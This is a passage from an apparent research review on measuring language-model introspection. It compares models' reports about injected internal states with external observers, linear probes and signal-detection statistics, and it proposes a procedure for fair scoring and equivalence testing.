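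An injection removes the difficulty because it makes the activations depend on something outside the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore say that Lindsey's experiment demonstrates privileged access. Singh and colleagues agree that the injection test meets the condition by construction, but their three-way test makes them doubt that models treat an injection differently from a strange input.

### An unaltered copy of the model

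Even with an injection, the model may read its own altered answer before reporting. OWMI uses a text-only observer, the unaltered copy of the model, to rule this out. The observer answers the questions in the third person. It has the same knowledge and skills as the tested model, so a difference in ability cannot explain a margin between them.

Ferrara planned to use three observers: the copy, a stronger open model, and a classifier trained on outputs from other trials. A report would have to beat the best of them. Ferrara acknowledges that the main experiments used only the copy, the weakest of the three. A negative result still holds, because a report that can't beat the weakest observer can't beat the best one either, but a positive result would have required all three.

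In the main experiment, the copy was an even weaker observer. The tested model answered before writing anything else, so the copy received only the benchmark question, which is the same on altered and sham trials. The copy therefore could not distinguish the two kinds of trial, and its AUROC had to be 0.5, so beating it only meant beating chance.

Comparing raw answers can suggest that a model has privileged access even when it can't tell altered trials from sham ones. On altered trials, Llama-3.1-8B's detection score was on average 0.500 higher than its copy's, and the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 was 0.295 higher than its copy's. But both models reported changes about as often on sham trials, and their AUROCs were 0.482 and 0.489, where 0.5 is chance. Both were more likely than their copies to say "yes", perhaps because the copies were answering about another model. The difference between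 a model's score and its copy's is informative only if both scores measure how well altered trials are distinguished from sham trials.

### Two ways to question the copy about injected pain

The November 2026 study *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, also by Ferrara, gives the copy much more text to read. It uses a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction, or one for sadness or fear, while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked what had changed and gave five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

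Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Ferrara also ran both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that removes their trained tendency to deny having feelings. This made five configurations.

Each trial had two versions. In the state version, the model processed the conversation with the direction added to the task and the answer. In the text-only version, the same model processed the same words and was asked the same question, with nothing added, so any difference between the two reports had to come from the injected state.

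The three smaller configurations gave 108 combinations of configuration, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 tasks in each. In 106 of them, the state report never named the right emotion on a task where the text-only report missed it. The other two had one such task each. Zero out of 120 is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.5%. Of these configurations, only Llama ever named injected pain, in 4 of 120 trials with the state and 3 of 120 from the text alone. In that combination, the state made Llama 6.7 percentage points more likely to report some change when injected with one of the emotions, but not to name it as pain.

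The altered answers contained recognisable signs of pain, even though the text-only reports named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials at the highest strength. Ferrara had an unaltered model judge the same answers as passages by someone else, and that model identified pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the configuration. In the text-only condition, the model was given the same words but asked about its own state, and it usually answered that nothing had changed.

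The reader is therefore harder to beat than the text-only condition. A model that named pain in 10% of state trials would have beaten the text-only condition by almost 10 points but scored below the reader.

One of the study's more positive results comes from runs in which Ferrara kept the direction active while the model answered the question. Under strong fear steering, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself but in only 7.5% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else, so it was not simply naming fear in whatever it judged. But the reader found fear in 62% to 78% of the fear-steered answers, so an outsider could learn more from the model's writing than from its report.

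For some states, graded reports reflected more than the text alone. Ferrara offered eleven options and measured how much the state changed each one's log-probability compared with the text alone. In Qwen2.5-7B at the highest strength, the correct option rose the most in 15% to 55% of tasks for joy, calm, ocean and music, compared with 9% by chance. Pain and sadness showed no reliable effect of this kind. The shifts seldom changed the answer. The share of trials in which the correct option ranked first differed by at most 9 percentage points between the state and text-only versions.

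### Why a linear probe is not an external observer

In the same study, a linear probe on the activations at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The probe has access to the internal state, which an external observer must not see, so its accuracy shows how much information was available for the model to report, not how well an external observer could do.

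A model that does worse than the probe has not used all the information in its activations. This result does not show how well an outside observer would have done without the activations. Matching the probe does not establish privileged access either, because anyone might have been able to infer the answer from the model's text.

Whether a classifier works as an external observer depends on the data it reads. Singh and colleagues' classifiers were also linear, but they read only the names in the prompt. Ferrara also ran the probe on the text-only version, where the activations contained nothing about the injection beyond what the words conveyed. Its accuracy was 58% to 77%, with chance at 50%. On this version the probe does work as an external observer, and like the reader, it could detect some of the emotion in the text.

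### Strict privileged access

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define the kind of quantity that such tests need. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

- an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it;
- the model can access it, because the model's internal states encode it.

Their September 2026 experiment meets the first condition by having the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe converts the model's activations into a score from 0 to 100 for a property such as how positive the sentence seems to be. The model sees the score and tries to raise it without knowing what it measures. An observer who reads the conversation sees the same sentence every turn and cannot tell which property raises the score. In Ji-An and colleagues' earlier version,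 a model could succeed by writing an obviously kind sentence.

When the text was fixed, four models showed no reliable control over their activations. In the sentiment task, the probe's output drifted upwards similarly whether the feedback rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. This tests control rather than reporting, but fixed text is just as useful for testing reports. In the location tasks, for example, it leaves an external observer able only to guess.

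Both conditions are harder to apply than they look. Aoki and colleagues treat sampling temperature as something an outside model can infer from the text, but the outside models in Song and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance. Whether a quantity counts as hidden from outsiders therefore depends on how capable the tested observers are. As for the second condition, encoding a state makes access to it possible but does not guarantee it. The models did not report the pain state even though it was encoded almost perfectly at the point where the report begins.

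### When an observer loses for the wrong reason

An observer may score lower than the tested model because that model is unfamiliar to it. In some studies, researchers train models to describe activations in words, and each model describes its own activations better than another model's. Singh and colleagues point out that a network has already learned to work with its own representations, while a network with a different design must first learn to translate them. A model's advantage in describing itself may therefore reflect familiarity rather than a special capacity for self-knowledge.

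Binder and colleagues' observers read text instead of activations, but a similar worry applies. Llama may have learned to predict its own behavior more easily because it already behaved that way. Testing each model as an observer of the other rules out a difference in general ability, but it cannot rule out unfamiliarity, since each observer has to learn behavior that differs from its own.

An unaltered copy solves this problem for injected states, because it has the same habits as the tested model and lacks only the injection. It would not help with Binder and colleagues' question. A copy of Llama with the same training would have the same weights, and therefore the same habits, so it would predict Llama exactly as well as Llama predicts itself. A copy can therefore serve as an external observer of what happens in a particular run, but not of facts about the weights.

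An observer can also lose because it has too little to read, like the copy in OWMI's main experiment, or because the question gives it no reason to use what it has read, like the text-only condition in the pain study. Beating such an observer proves very little. The observer should see everything the model could have read before answering, including the model's own output, and should get a question that directs it to that text. If researchers try several observers, the model should beat the best one, chosen on separate trials so that luck does not inflate its score.

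### Whether a positive margin is enough

Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also require a separate, second-order process that monitors the model's own processing. If only this process fails, the answer should still be right but the confidence attached to it should be inaccurate, whereas a failure of ordinary processing should make the answer itself wrong.

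Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, also require more than accuracy, using the word introspection only for reports that are both accurate and grounded, as in Lindsey's first two conditions. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences about five features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They never trained the model to describe these preferences.

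Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences without being trained to do so.

An outside observer could still have matched the model's self-report. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the model's preferences from its choices by logistic regression, and anyone with enough of those choices could do the same. The observer margin would then be zero or negative, even if the model's report came directly from the representation that drives its choices.

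Atkinson and colleagues looked for that shared cause inside the model. They trained 32 pairs of adapters that made similarly good choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They then measured which parts of each adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the patterns are the same.

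A model could therefore introspect without scoring higher than an observer, just as a person can feel hungry while a friend who saw them skip lunch is equally sure that they're hungry. In that case, researchers cannot tell from the scores where the model's report came from and have to look for the cause inside the model.

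## How scoring choices change who comes out ahead

The scoring method can change whether a model seems to know more about its own state than an observer does. In this constructed comparison, both judge the same 100 altered and 100 sham trials. The model answers only "yes" or "no", with a hit rate of 0.20 and no false alarms. The observer gives each trial a graded score and has an AUROC of 0.70, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74 if its evidence follows the equal-spread normal model.

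| Scoring rule | Model | Observer | Ahead | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the answers as recorded | 0.60 | 0.70 | Observer | How often does a random altered trial score above a random sham trial? |
| Hit rate with at most 1% false alarms | 20% | 5.7% | Model | How many alterations can a user catch who tolerates almost no false alarms? |
| d′ | 1.75 | 0.74 | Model | How far apart are the two distributions of evidence, if both are normal with equal spread? |
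| Best attainable H − F | 0.20 | 0.29 | Observer | How good can yes/no decisions be if a hit is worth as much as a false alarm costs? |

For the last row, the researcher tries every cut-off on the observer's scores and keeps the one with the largest gap between hits and false alarms. That cut-off gives about 64% hits and 36% false alarms. The model's answers have only one cut-off, so its H − F stays at 0.20.

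The model is Reporter A again, so its d′ of 1.75 relies on assuming normal distributions and on a correction for having no false alarms. If that estimate were right, a model with the same d′ but a less strict threshold would reach an H − F of 0.62 and an AUROC of 0.89, and would score highest in all four rows.

### What a false alarm costs

Choosing between these rules is easier once the researcher specifies what the answers are for. Suppose half the trials contain an alteration, a hit earns one point and a false alarm loses k points. The score to maximise is then H − kF. The model scores 0.20 whatever k is, because it has no false alarms. The observer can choose a stricter cut-off as k rises, but its best score still falls, from 0.29 at k = 1 to 0.20 at k = 1.3 and 0.09 at k = 2. The model therefore scores higher when k is above about 1.3.

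Alterations may also be rare. If only one trial in ten contains one, there are nine sham trials for every altered trial, and the score per altered trial becomes H − 9kF. With k = 1, the observer can gain almost nothing by ever answering "yes". The model still scores 0.20 if its true false-alarm rate is zero. But its results on 100 sham trials are also consistent with a rate of 3%, which would give it 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07. It breaks even at 2.2%, so the results don't show whether acting on its answers would do more good than harm.

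### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

Memory researchers face the same problem when they ask people whether they have seen a picture before. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical people, Tim and John, who each judge 1,000 old pictures and 1,000 new ones.

| | Old pictures called "old" | New pictures called "old" | H − F | d′ |
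|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 800 | 150 | 0.65 | 1.88 |
| Tim, with a lax criterion | 900 | 500 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Tim, with John's criterion | 850 | 100 | 0.75 | 2.32 |

In the first two rows, John scores higher than Tim on every common measure of memory. But when Tim requires as strong a feeling of familiarity as John does, Tim has more hits and fewer false alarms than John. Tim's memory is the same in both of his rows, yet his d′ rises from 1.28 to 2.32. d′ is meant to remove the effect of the criterion, but it assumes an equal-spread normal model, which Tim's evidence does not follow.

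Brady and colleagues argue that all these measures are meant to estimate who would have more hits if both people had the same number of false alarms. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person are not enough to determine this, so they recommend either collecting a full ROC curve or asking which of two pictures the person saw.

In the constructed comparison, the researcher knows the observer's hit rate at every false-alarm rate but the model's at only one. If the model reached a higher false-alarm rate, F, by guessing "yes" at random on some trials, its hit rate would be 0.20 + 0.80F. That would be higher than the observer's up to a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Graded answers might show that the model can do better, but the yes/no answers only establish that it can do as well as this random guessing would allow.

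### Different statistics for the two sides

A chart in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* plots the AUROC of the models' reports on the same axis as the accuracy of a linear probe on the same activations. The reports had an AUROC of about 0.50, while the probe was right on 95.8% of held-out activations in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Ferrara combines the two statistics because both equal 0.5 at chance.

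Accuracy and AUROC can both be 0.5 at chance but differ at better performance levels. Under the equal-spread normal model with a well-placed cut-off, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, and 95.8% to about 0.99. A graded report with an AUROC of 0.80 would appear to beat the Mistral probe on this chart, although the probe's AUROC would probably be higher.

The mismatch matters little here. The AUROC of yes/no answers equals their balanced accuracy, so the chart in effect compares accuracy with accuracy. A less visible difference remains, because training gave the probe a suitable cut-off while the models had to use whatever criterion they already had. For Qwen, which almost always answered "no", a fairer chart would compare the AUROC of its confidence ratings with the AUROC of the probe's raw scores.

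Accuracy can also be an unfair way to compare two classifiers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of building a probe for behaviours such as deception. They chose AUROC because accuracy needs a threshold, and no single threshold suited both kinds of probe. One kind produced scores centred on zero and the other did not, so a threshold of zero would have put the second kind at a disadvantage even if it ranked the examples equally well.

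In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, and the apparent effect depended on how it was measured. The first measure was how strongly the model leaned towards calling a candid reply sycophantic when steered while reading it. The second was another model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how sycophantic the steered model's newly generated replies were. At one setting, the first measure moved in the wrong direction by about half to nine tenths of the normal gap between candid and sycophantic examples, while the rating rose from about 1 to more than 9.

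The generated text was also much less coherent at that setting, so the high rating may exaggerate the change. But a researcher who scored a model's judgement by the first measure and an outside reader's by the second would be comparing different quantities. Bajwa and Poesio recommend the first measure for monitoring what a model perceives and the second for changing what it does.

A comparison can be unequal in the amount of training as well as in the statistic, as it was between the model and the input classifiers in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Singh and colleagues also took the model's scores from the original publication but averaged the classifiers' scores over 15 random splits of the data. The model and the classifiers were therefore not scored on the same test cases, so a paired interval for the difference can't be calculated. Their other comparison, on labels derived from the main directions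 of variation in a model's activations, was fairer because the classifiers received as many training examples as the model had in its prompt. The classifiers still matched or outperformed the model.

### Requiring the right word for a hit

Lindsey's summary score requires the right concept for a hit but not for a false alarm. If n is the share of detections in which the model names the right concept, the score is

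net score = nH − F

Suppose a model detects 60% of injections, raises false alarms on 40% of sham trials, and names the right concept in a quarter of its detections. Its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate (H − F) is +0.20, but its net score, which counts only correctly named detections as hits, is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. The net score is negative because the model names concepts poorly, but its "yes" is still evidence that an injection took place.

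Lindsey found that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, generally raised many false alarms, and that none had a net score above zero. Lindsey took this as a sign that later training is essential for strong introspective performance. The net score alone cannot rule out that these models detected concepts without naming them. But in the base version of Gemma3-27B, the detection rate, with or without naming, was also no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the stricter scoring does not explain that model's result.

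A positive net score is more informative, because n cannot exceed 1 and so H − F must be at least as high as the net score. Three of Lindsey's "helpful-only" models had significantly more correct identifications than false alarms, so they detected injections even if their naming was unreliable.

Requiring the model to name the injected concept as well as detect the injection gives an unfair advantage to an observer that answers only "yes" or "no". At strength 2, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections and also named the concept on 4.6%, with no false alarms. A hypothetical observer that detected 8% with no false alarms would lose to the model on detection alone, but would beat it if the model also had to name the concept. Either the observer should have to name the concept too, or both should be scored on detection alone.

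If a correct answer requires naming the injected word, sham trials need a matching criterion. A researcher can assign each sham trial a random word from the same list and count how often the model claims a thought about that word. With a list of 50 words, a model that always reports "apple" would be right on 2% of injection trials and match the assigned word on about 2% of sham trials, so the difference would correctly be about zero. Researchers still have to report the ordinary false-alarm rate beside this score, because a model could claim thoughts on every sham trial and rarely name the assigned word.

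*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the imbalance by separately scoring correct positions on injection trials and correct "none" answers on sham trials. Because the options are fixed, the researchers don't need a second model to judge whether a free description is close enough.

Psychologists have made a similar scoring choice in studies of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss an unexpected object in plain view. Some earlier researchers counted people as "blind" if they said they had noticed the object but could not describe it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) criticise this scoring in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, arguing that someone can see an object without remembering its colour or shape.

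People who answer "no" can still have some information about what appeared. In their first experiment, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side a red line had appeared on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, the researchers showed some participants no extra object and found that people were biased towards saying "no". Scoring people who failed to describe the object as not having noticed it would have made sensitivity look even lower.

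### Answers that cannot be scored

Language models sometimes return no usable answer, for example because they reach the token limit while reasoning or produce text that the scoring program cannot read. A researcher can drop the trial and the one paired with it, or keep the trial and count it as no evidence of a change. For yes/no answers, keeping it has the same effect as scoring it as "no".

Ferrara scored two sets of OWMI experiments in two ways, first dropping incomplete pairs and then counting unusable answers as "no". In the larger set, the first method left 11,216 pairs and gave a d′ of +0.0039, while the second gave −0.122. The first 95% interval was entirely above zero and the second entirely below it. In the smaller set, d′ fell from +0.022 to −0.061.

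Scores shifted because alterations made answers harder to read. In the smaller set, 14.4% of answers were unusable on altered trials and 11.1% on sham trials, so the second method added more "no" answers to the altered trials. Ferrara points out that the shift was larger where this imbalance was larger. Mistral's answers were unusable 6.7 percentage points more often on altered trials than on sham trials, and its d′ fell by 0.250.

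The effect of counting unreadable answers as "no" also depends on the model's usual answer. Suppose 90% of a model's readable answers are "yes" on both kinds of trial, and 20% of altered trials and 13% of sham trials are unreadable. Counting the unreadable answers as "no" gives H = 0.72, F = 0.78, and a d′ of −0.20. If the readable answers were all "no" instead, it would change nothing. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B's d′ moved by only 0.0004 despite a gap of 2.7 points in its unreadable answers.

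The bias can also make a model appear to succeed. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of Ferrara's models, produced a usable report on about one trial in seven. Its ten complete pairs showed no discrimination, but counting failures as "no" produced a d′ of 0.83, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.18. Under this method, a model that says "yes" every time it answers will seem to detect alterations if it answers more often on altered trials.

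Neither method gives a limit on what the missing answers might have been. If 14.4% of altered answers and 11.1% of sham answers are missing, H − F can vary by 25.5 percentage points depending on how they are filled in. That range is pessimistic, because it allows every missing altered answer to be "yes" and every missing sham answer to be "no". But it shows that when many answers are missing, a small difference cannot be established without an assumption about why they are missing.

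When a model is compared with an observer, the two may fail to give usable answers on different trials. Ferrara's text-only observer gave no usable answer on 7.3% of trials, about half the model's rate on altered trials, though the observer's question was also worded differently. Llama-3.1-8B had 56 complete pairs for the comparison with sham trials, 64 for the observer and 34 for random perturbations, and these three results cover overlapping but different sets of trials.

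One of Ferrara's findings holds under both methods. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was 0.647 with unusable answers dropped and 0.653 with them kept. The model gave unusable answers on at most 2% of trials in the experiment, so the choice of method affected few trials.

### Cells with very few "yes" answers

When Ferrara split the smaller set of experiments by type of component altered, sparse-autoencoder features had the largest d′, at 0.232 over 192 pairs. The AUROC for the same answers was 0.5026, almost exactly the chance level of 0.5.

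Both numbers fit a difference of one answer. If the model said "yes" on one of 192 altered trials and on none of 192 sham trials, then

AUROC = (1 + 1/192) / 2 = 0.5026

For d′, Ferrara replaced a rate of zero with 1/(2N), which is 1/384 here:

d′ = z(1/192) − z(1/384) = −2.562 + 2.794 = 0.232

The z function is so steep near zero that a difference of half an observation becomes a quarter of a standard deviation. The log-linear correction would give a d′ of 0.38 for the same answers. Gemma-2-9B's d′ of 0.531 in the eight-model experiment has a similar origin, since it is consistent with two "yes" answers on 88 altered trials and none on 88 sham trials. Its AUROC was 0.511.

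Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of yes/no experiments to compare the average d′ under the two corrections. The log-linear correction always gave an average below the true value. The 1/(2N) correction was usually more biased, and its average could be too high or too low. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) correction gave an average d′ of 0.56.

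The bias was larger for very strict and very lax criteria. A correction can therefore make one of two equally good discriminators, such as a model and an observer, appear better if one hardly ever says "yes" and the other uses both answers freely. Hautus recommends ratings instead of yes/no answers, since a researcher can then merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1. If only yes/no answers are available, researchers should report the raw counts alongside d′, such as "one of 192 against none of 192", to avoid misleading readers.

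### Pooling reporters with different criteria

Ferrara's larger set contained two models. Qwen2.5-7B's d′ was 0.017 and Mistral-7B's was 0.022, but the d′ of their pooled answers was only 0.0039. Pooled d′ can be lower than both models' scores because it is calculated from the combined answers, not by averaging the two scores.

The effect is easier to see in an invented example with larger numbers. Two reporters have the same d′ and contribute equal numbers of trials, but one is strict and the other lax.

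| | H | F | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reporter | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.136 | 1.00 |
| Lax reporter | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.136 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 0.568 | 0.432 | 0.136 | 0.34 |

Each reporter's rates lie near 0 or 1, where a small difference between H and F corresponds to a large difference in z. Pooling moves the rates to the middle of the scale, where the same gap between H and F produces a much smaller difference in z. The pooled data therefore look as if they came from one reporter with poor evidence, when they came from two reporters with better evidence and different thresholds for saying "yes".

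The published d′ and AUROC values for Qwen and Mistral imply that Qwen said "yes" on about 2% to 3% of trials and Mistral on about 95%. When their trials are pooled, the "yes" rate is about a third. The pooled hit rate minus false-alarm rate (H − F) was 0.0014, between the individual models' values of about 0.0010 and 0.0022. All of these effects are negligible, but pooling would shrink a large effect through the same arithmetic.

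Morey et al. (2008) showed that combining hits and false alarms across people or test items distorts d′ even with unlimited trials. They recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's and item's values while sharing information between them. Nartker and colleagues had to pool their data because they could use only one trial per participant, after which the object would no longer be unexpected. They therefore treated thousands of people as one "super subject". They note that if participants' criteria varied, their yes/no estimates of sensitivity would be too low, but their left/right choices would be unaffected.

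The same problem can arise with a single language model if its criterion depends on the prompt, as Llama-3.1-8B's did on the labels in the location task with a "none" option. Pooling yes/no detections over such prompts would lower the model's d′ but not that of an observer that kept the same criterion throughout, so the observer could score higher for that reason alone.

Pooling can also make reporters appear to discriminate between altered and sham trials when none of them do, if the mix of trials differs between reporters. Suppose one reporter says "yes" on 5% of all trials and another on 95%, and neither responds to alterations. If the first contributes 30 altered and 70 sham trials and the second 70 altered and 30 sham, the pooled rates are H = 0.68 and F = 0.32, which give a d′ of 0.94. Keeping altered and sham trials in pairs prevents this, so a researcher who drops a trial has good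 reason to drop its partner too.

An AUROC over graded scores pooled across models compares one model's altered trials with another's sham trials, so a general difference between the models' scores adds noise. Calculating an AUROC within each model or prompt and then averaging avoids those comparisons.

### A procedure for comparing a model with an observer

The following steps remove most of the scope for choosing a winner after seeing the data.

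1. Give both sides the same trials. If either side's answer is missing, treat that trial in the same way for both. An observer that learns from examples should get as many as the model, or the researcher should report how its score changes with the number.

2. Ask the same question and tell both sides how many trials contain an alteration. Changing "your computation" to "the model's computation" may be necessary, but it can alter the readiness to say "yes", so both sides need their own sham trials with their own wording.

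3. Collect answers in the same format. If the observer gives probabilities, the model should give probabilities too. The logit difference is suitable if it is available for both. If the model can only say "yes" or "no", the researcher can turn the observer's scores into "yes" and "no" at the false-alarm rate the model had.

4. Score both sides by the same rule, and make the rule fit the claim. If a hit requires the right concept from the model, it should require it from the observer as well. Detection and naming should have separate scores.

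5. Plot both full ROC curves, separately for each model and prompt. If one curve is higher everywhere, every reasonable rule will favour that side. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the false-alarm rate, and the total area hides this.

6. Choose the false-alarm rate for the main comparison before collecting the data, on the basis of how people will use the reports. For example, a team that checks 10,000 conversations a day and can investigate 100 false alarms needs a rate of 1%. The researcher then finds each side's cut-off on one set of sham trials and measures hits and false alarms on another.

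7. Put a confidence interval on the observer margin itself. To do this, the researcher draws test items at random with replacement, keeping all of the model's and the observer's answers to an item together, and recalculates the margin each time. The middle 95% of several thousand such margins is the interval.

8. Report the result with missing answers dropped and with missing answers counted as no evidence, along with the share missing on altered and sham trials for each side. If the sign of the margin changes, the data do not show who is ahead.

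Pairing in step 7 matters because some items are easy for everyone, so the errors in the model's and the observer's AUROCs are correlated. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 and the correlation is 0.6. The standard error of the margin is then 0.036, compared with 0.057 if the researcher ignores the pairing. A margin of 0.08 is 2.2 standard errors from zero with pairing and 1.4 without it.

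In the constructed comparison, the model's false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, so the observer should be allowed the same rate, which raises its hit rate from 5.7% to about 13%. The model's 20 hits in 100 trials are compatible with a true hit rate of about 13% to 29%, so it is probably ahead for a user who needs very few false alarms. For a user who can accept false alarms on a third of sham trials, only the observer's hit rate is known, and the next step is to ask the model for graded answers.

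## Null results, sensitivity checks and sample size

A model that can report its state may still score at chance. The alteration may have left nothing to report, the question or the scoring may have missed a report, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest ability. Ferrara addressed all three possibilities in Open-Weight Masked Introspection (OWMI), where no model's yes/no answers usefully distinguished altered runs from sham runs.

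### Checking that the alteration left a trace

Ferrara trained linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to tell altered runs from sham runs. Each probe was trained on 144 examples and tested on 48 new ones. Accuracy was 95.8% for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, with chance at 50%. With so few test cases, Mistral's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 85%. To estimate what chance alone could produce, Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. The top 5% of these shuffled probes scored at least 62.5%, and none matched the real ones.

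These probes read layer 16, where the alteration was made, and a trace there might fade before the model forms an answer. Ferrara therefore also probed later layers. At layers 20 and 24, the probes made no errors in either model, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The information was still available late in the network, at least in these two models. The other six models had no probes, so their chance-level scores could mean that the alteration left no readable trace.

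### A model trained to give the report

A positive control is a case where the researcher knows the effect exists. If a test misses the effect there, its null results elsewhere can't be trusted. Ferrara made a positive control by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The alterations replaced activations with a random direction. When tested on 100 new directions, the copy reported a change on all 100 altered trials and on none of 100 sham trials.

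Its d′ was 5.15, but because the score was perfect, that figure depends only on the correction and the number of trials. A perfect score on 1,000 trials of each kind would have given 6.58.

The control shows that OWMI can detect a strong report, but it provides less evidence about weak ones. The fine-tuned copy also learned the required answer format along with the task, so a model without that training might have had some access to its state but failed to report that state in the required format.

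### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true AUROC were exactly 0.5. The result depends on sample size as well as ability, so a small experiment can miss a useful ability and a very large one can detect a negligible one. Over 11,216 pairs, Ferrara's pooled d′ was 0.0039, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0017 to 0.0062. The interval excludes zero, so by the usual standard the models detected the alterations "significantly". Yet the AUROC was about 0.5007, or seven more correct rankings per 10,000 comparisons than expected by chance.

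An equivalence test asks instead whether the advantage is smaller than some margin. With a margin of 0.15 percentage points, it works as follows.

1. Mark off the range around chance, here from 0.4985 to 0.5015.
2. Test whether the true AUROC could be 0.5015 or higher. The estimate is 0.08 points below that limit. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.0215 points, so the gap is about 3.7 standard errors, and a result this low would occur about once in 10,000 experiments.
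3. Test whether the true AUROC could be 0.4985 or lower. The estimate is 0.22 points above that limit, or about ten standard errors.
4. If both tests reject, conclude that the true value lies inside the range. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole test.

A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data could choose one that is easy to pass. Ferrara avoided this by calculating the smallest margin at which both tests reject:

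margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

At the 5% level z is 1.645, which gives 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.0215 ≈ 0.105 points. Ferrara reports an advantage below 0.11 points at that level and below 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. For yes/no answers, 0.15 points of AUROC equals 0.3 points of H − F, or three extra "yes" answers per 1,000 alterations, which is too few for any monitoring system to use.

### Why the interval is so narrow

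The number of trials alone does not explain this precision. Ferrara's planning simulation gave an expected interval width of 1.235 d′ units for 32 test items. If the width shrinks with the square root of the sample, 11,216 independent pairs would give a width of about 0.066. The actual width was 0.0045, about 15 times narrower.

The published figures imply that the models answered differently in the altered and sham runs in only about 20 of the 11,216 pairs. A model that always answers "no" produces a very narrow interval around chance, however much evidence it has. The bound therefore applies to the yes/no answers and not to the evidence behind them, and Qwen's confidence ratings did separate altered from sham runs. An equivalence test on the yes–no logit difference would be more informative about what the models could have reported.

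The bound is also an average over questions and alteration strengths, so it doesn't rule out detection of the few strongest alterations. It applies only to pairs with two usable answers, because counting missing answers differently changes d′ by far more than the width of the interval.

### Trained detectors and the new-skill objection

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from the internal state to the report. The fine-tuned copy shows that training can create such a path, but not that the original model already had a blocked one.

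In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report and name injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Detection in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on unaltered prompts.

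If training reveals an existing ability to notice disturbances, the improvement should extend well beyond the training material, but here it did so only in part. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, the trained Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, and at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It detected no purely random directions, although the training had included random vectors as examples of "no injection". The training also lowered the model's score on school arithmetic from 82.8% to 13.0%, so it changed much more than the model's willingness to report injections.

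Fonseca Rivera and Africa nevertheless argue that training redirects an existing computation. They point out that in the original Gemma, a simple linear formula also predicts how an injected vector changes the last layer's activations. This shows only that the disturbance travels through the network predictably, and training could still have added the step that turns it into a "yes".

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support for the new-skill objection. They trained small models to report quantities such as a single neuron's activation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the neuron's natural values well. But when the researchers replaced the value during a run, reports about late-layer neurons mostly did not reflect the replacement. The models had learned to estimate the value from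 correlated signals. Training on replaced values largely fixed this, but the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers outside the training set. Tang and colleagues conclude that models cannot report some of their natural signals until training changes them.

Ferrara's positive control is less open to the first problem, because the alterations are assigned at random, so the text contains no other signal to learn from. Training may still have built a new classifier inside the model.

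Some evidence favours an existing ability. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues gave two models new preferences through training, then trained them to report those preferences accurately. The models also became better at reporting preferences they already had, in areas that neither round of training had covered. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other, so the training evidently taught more than a set of answers. However, these preferences are lasting traits, not states that arise during a single run.

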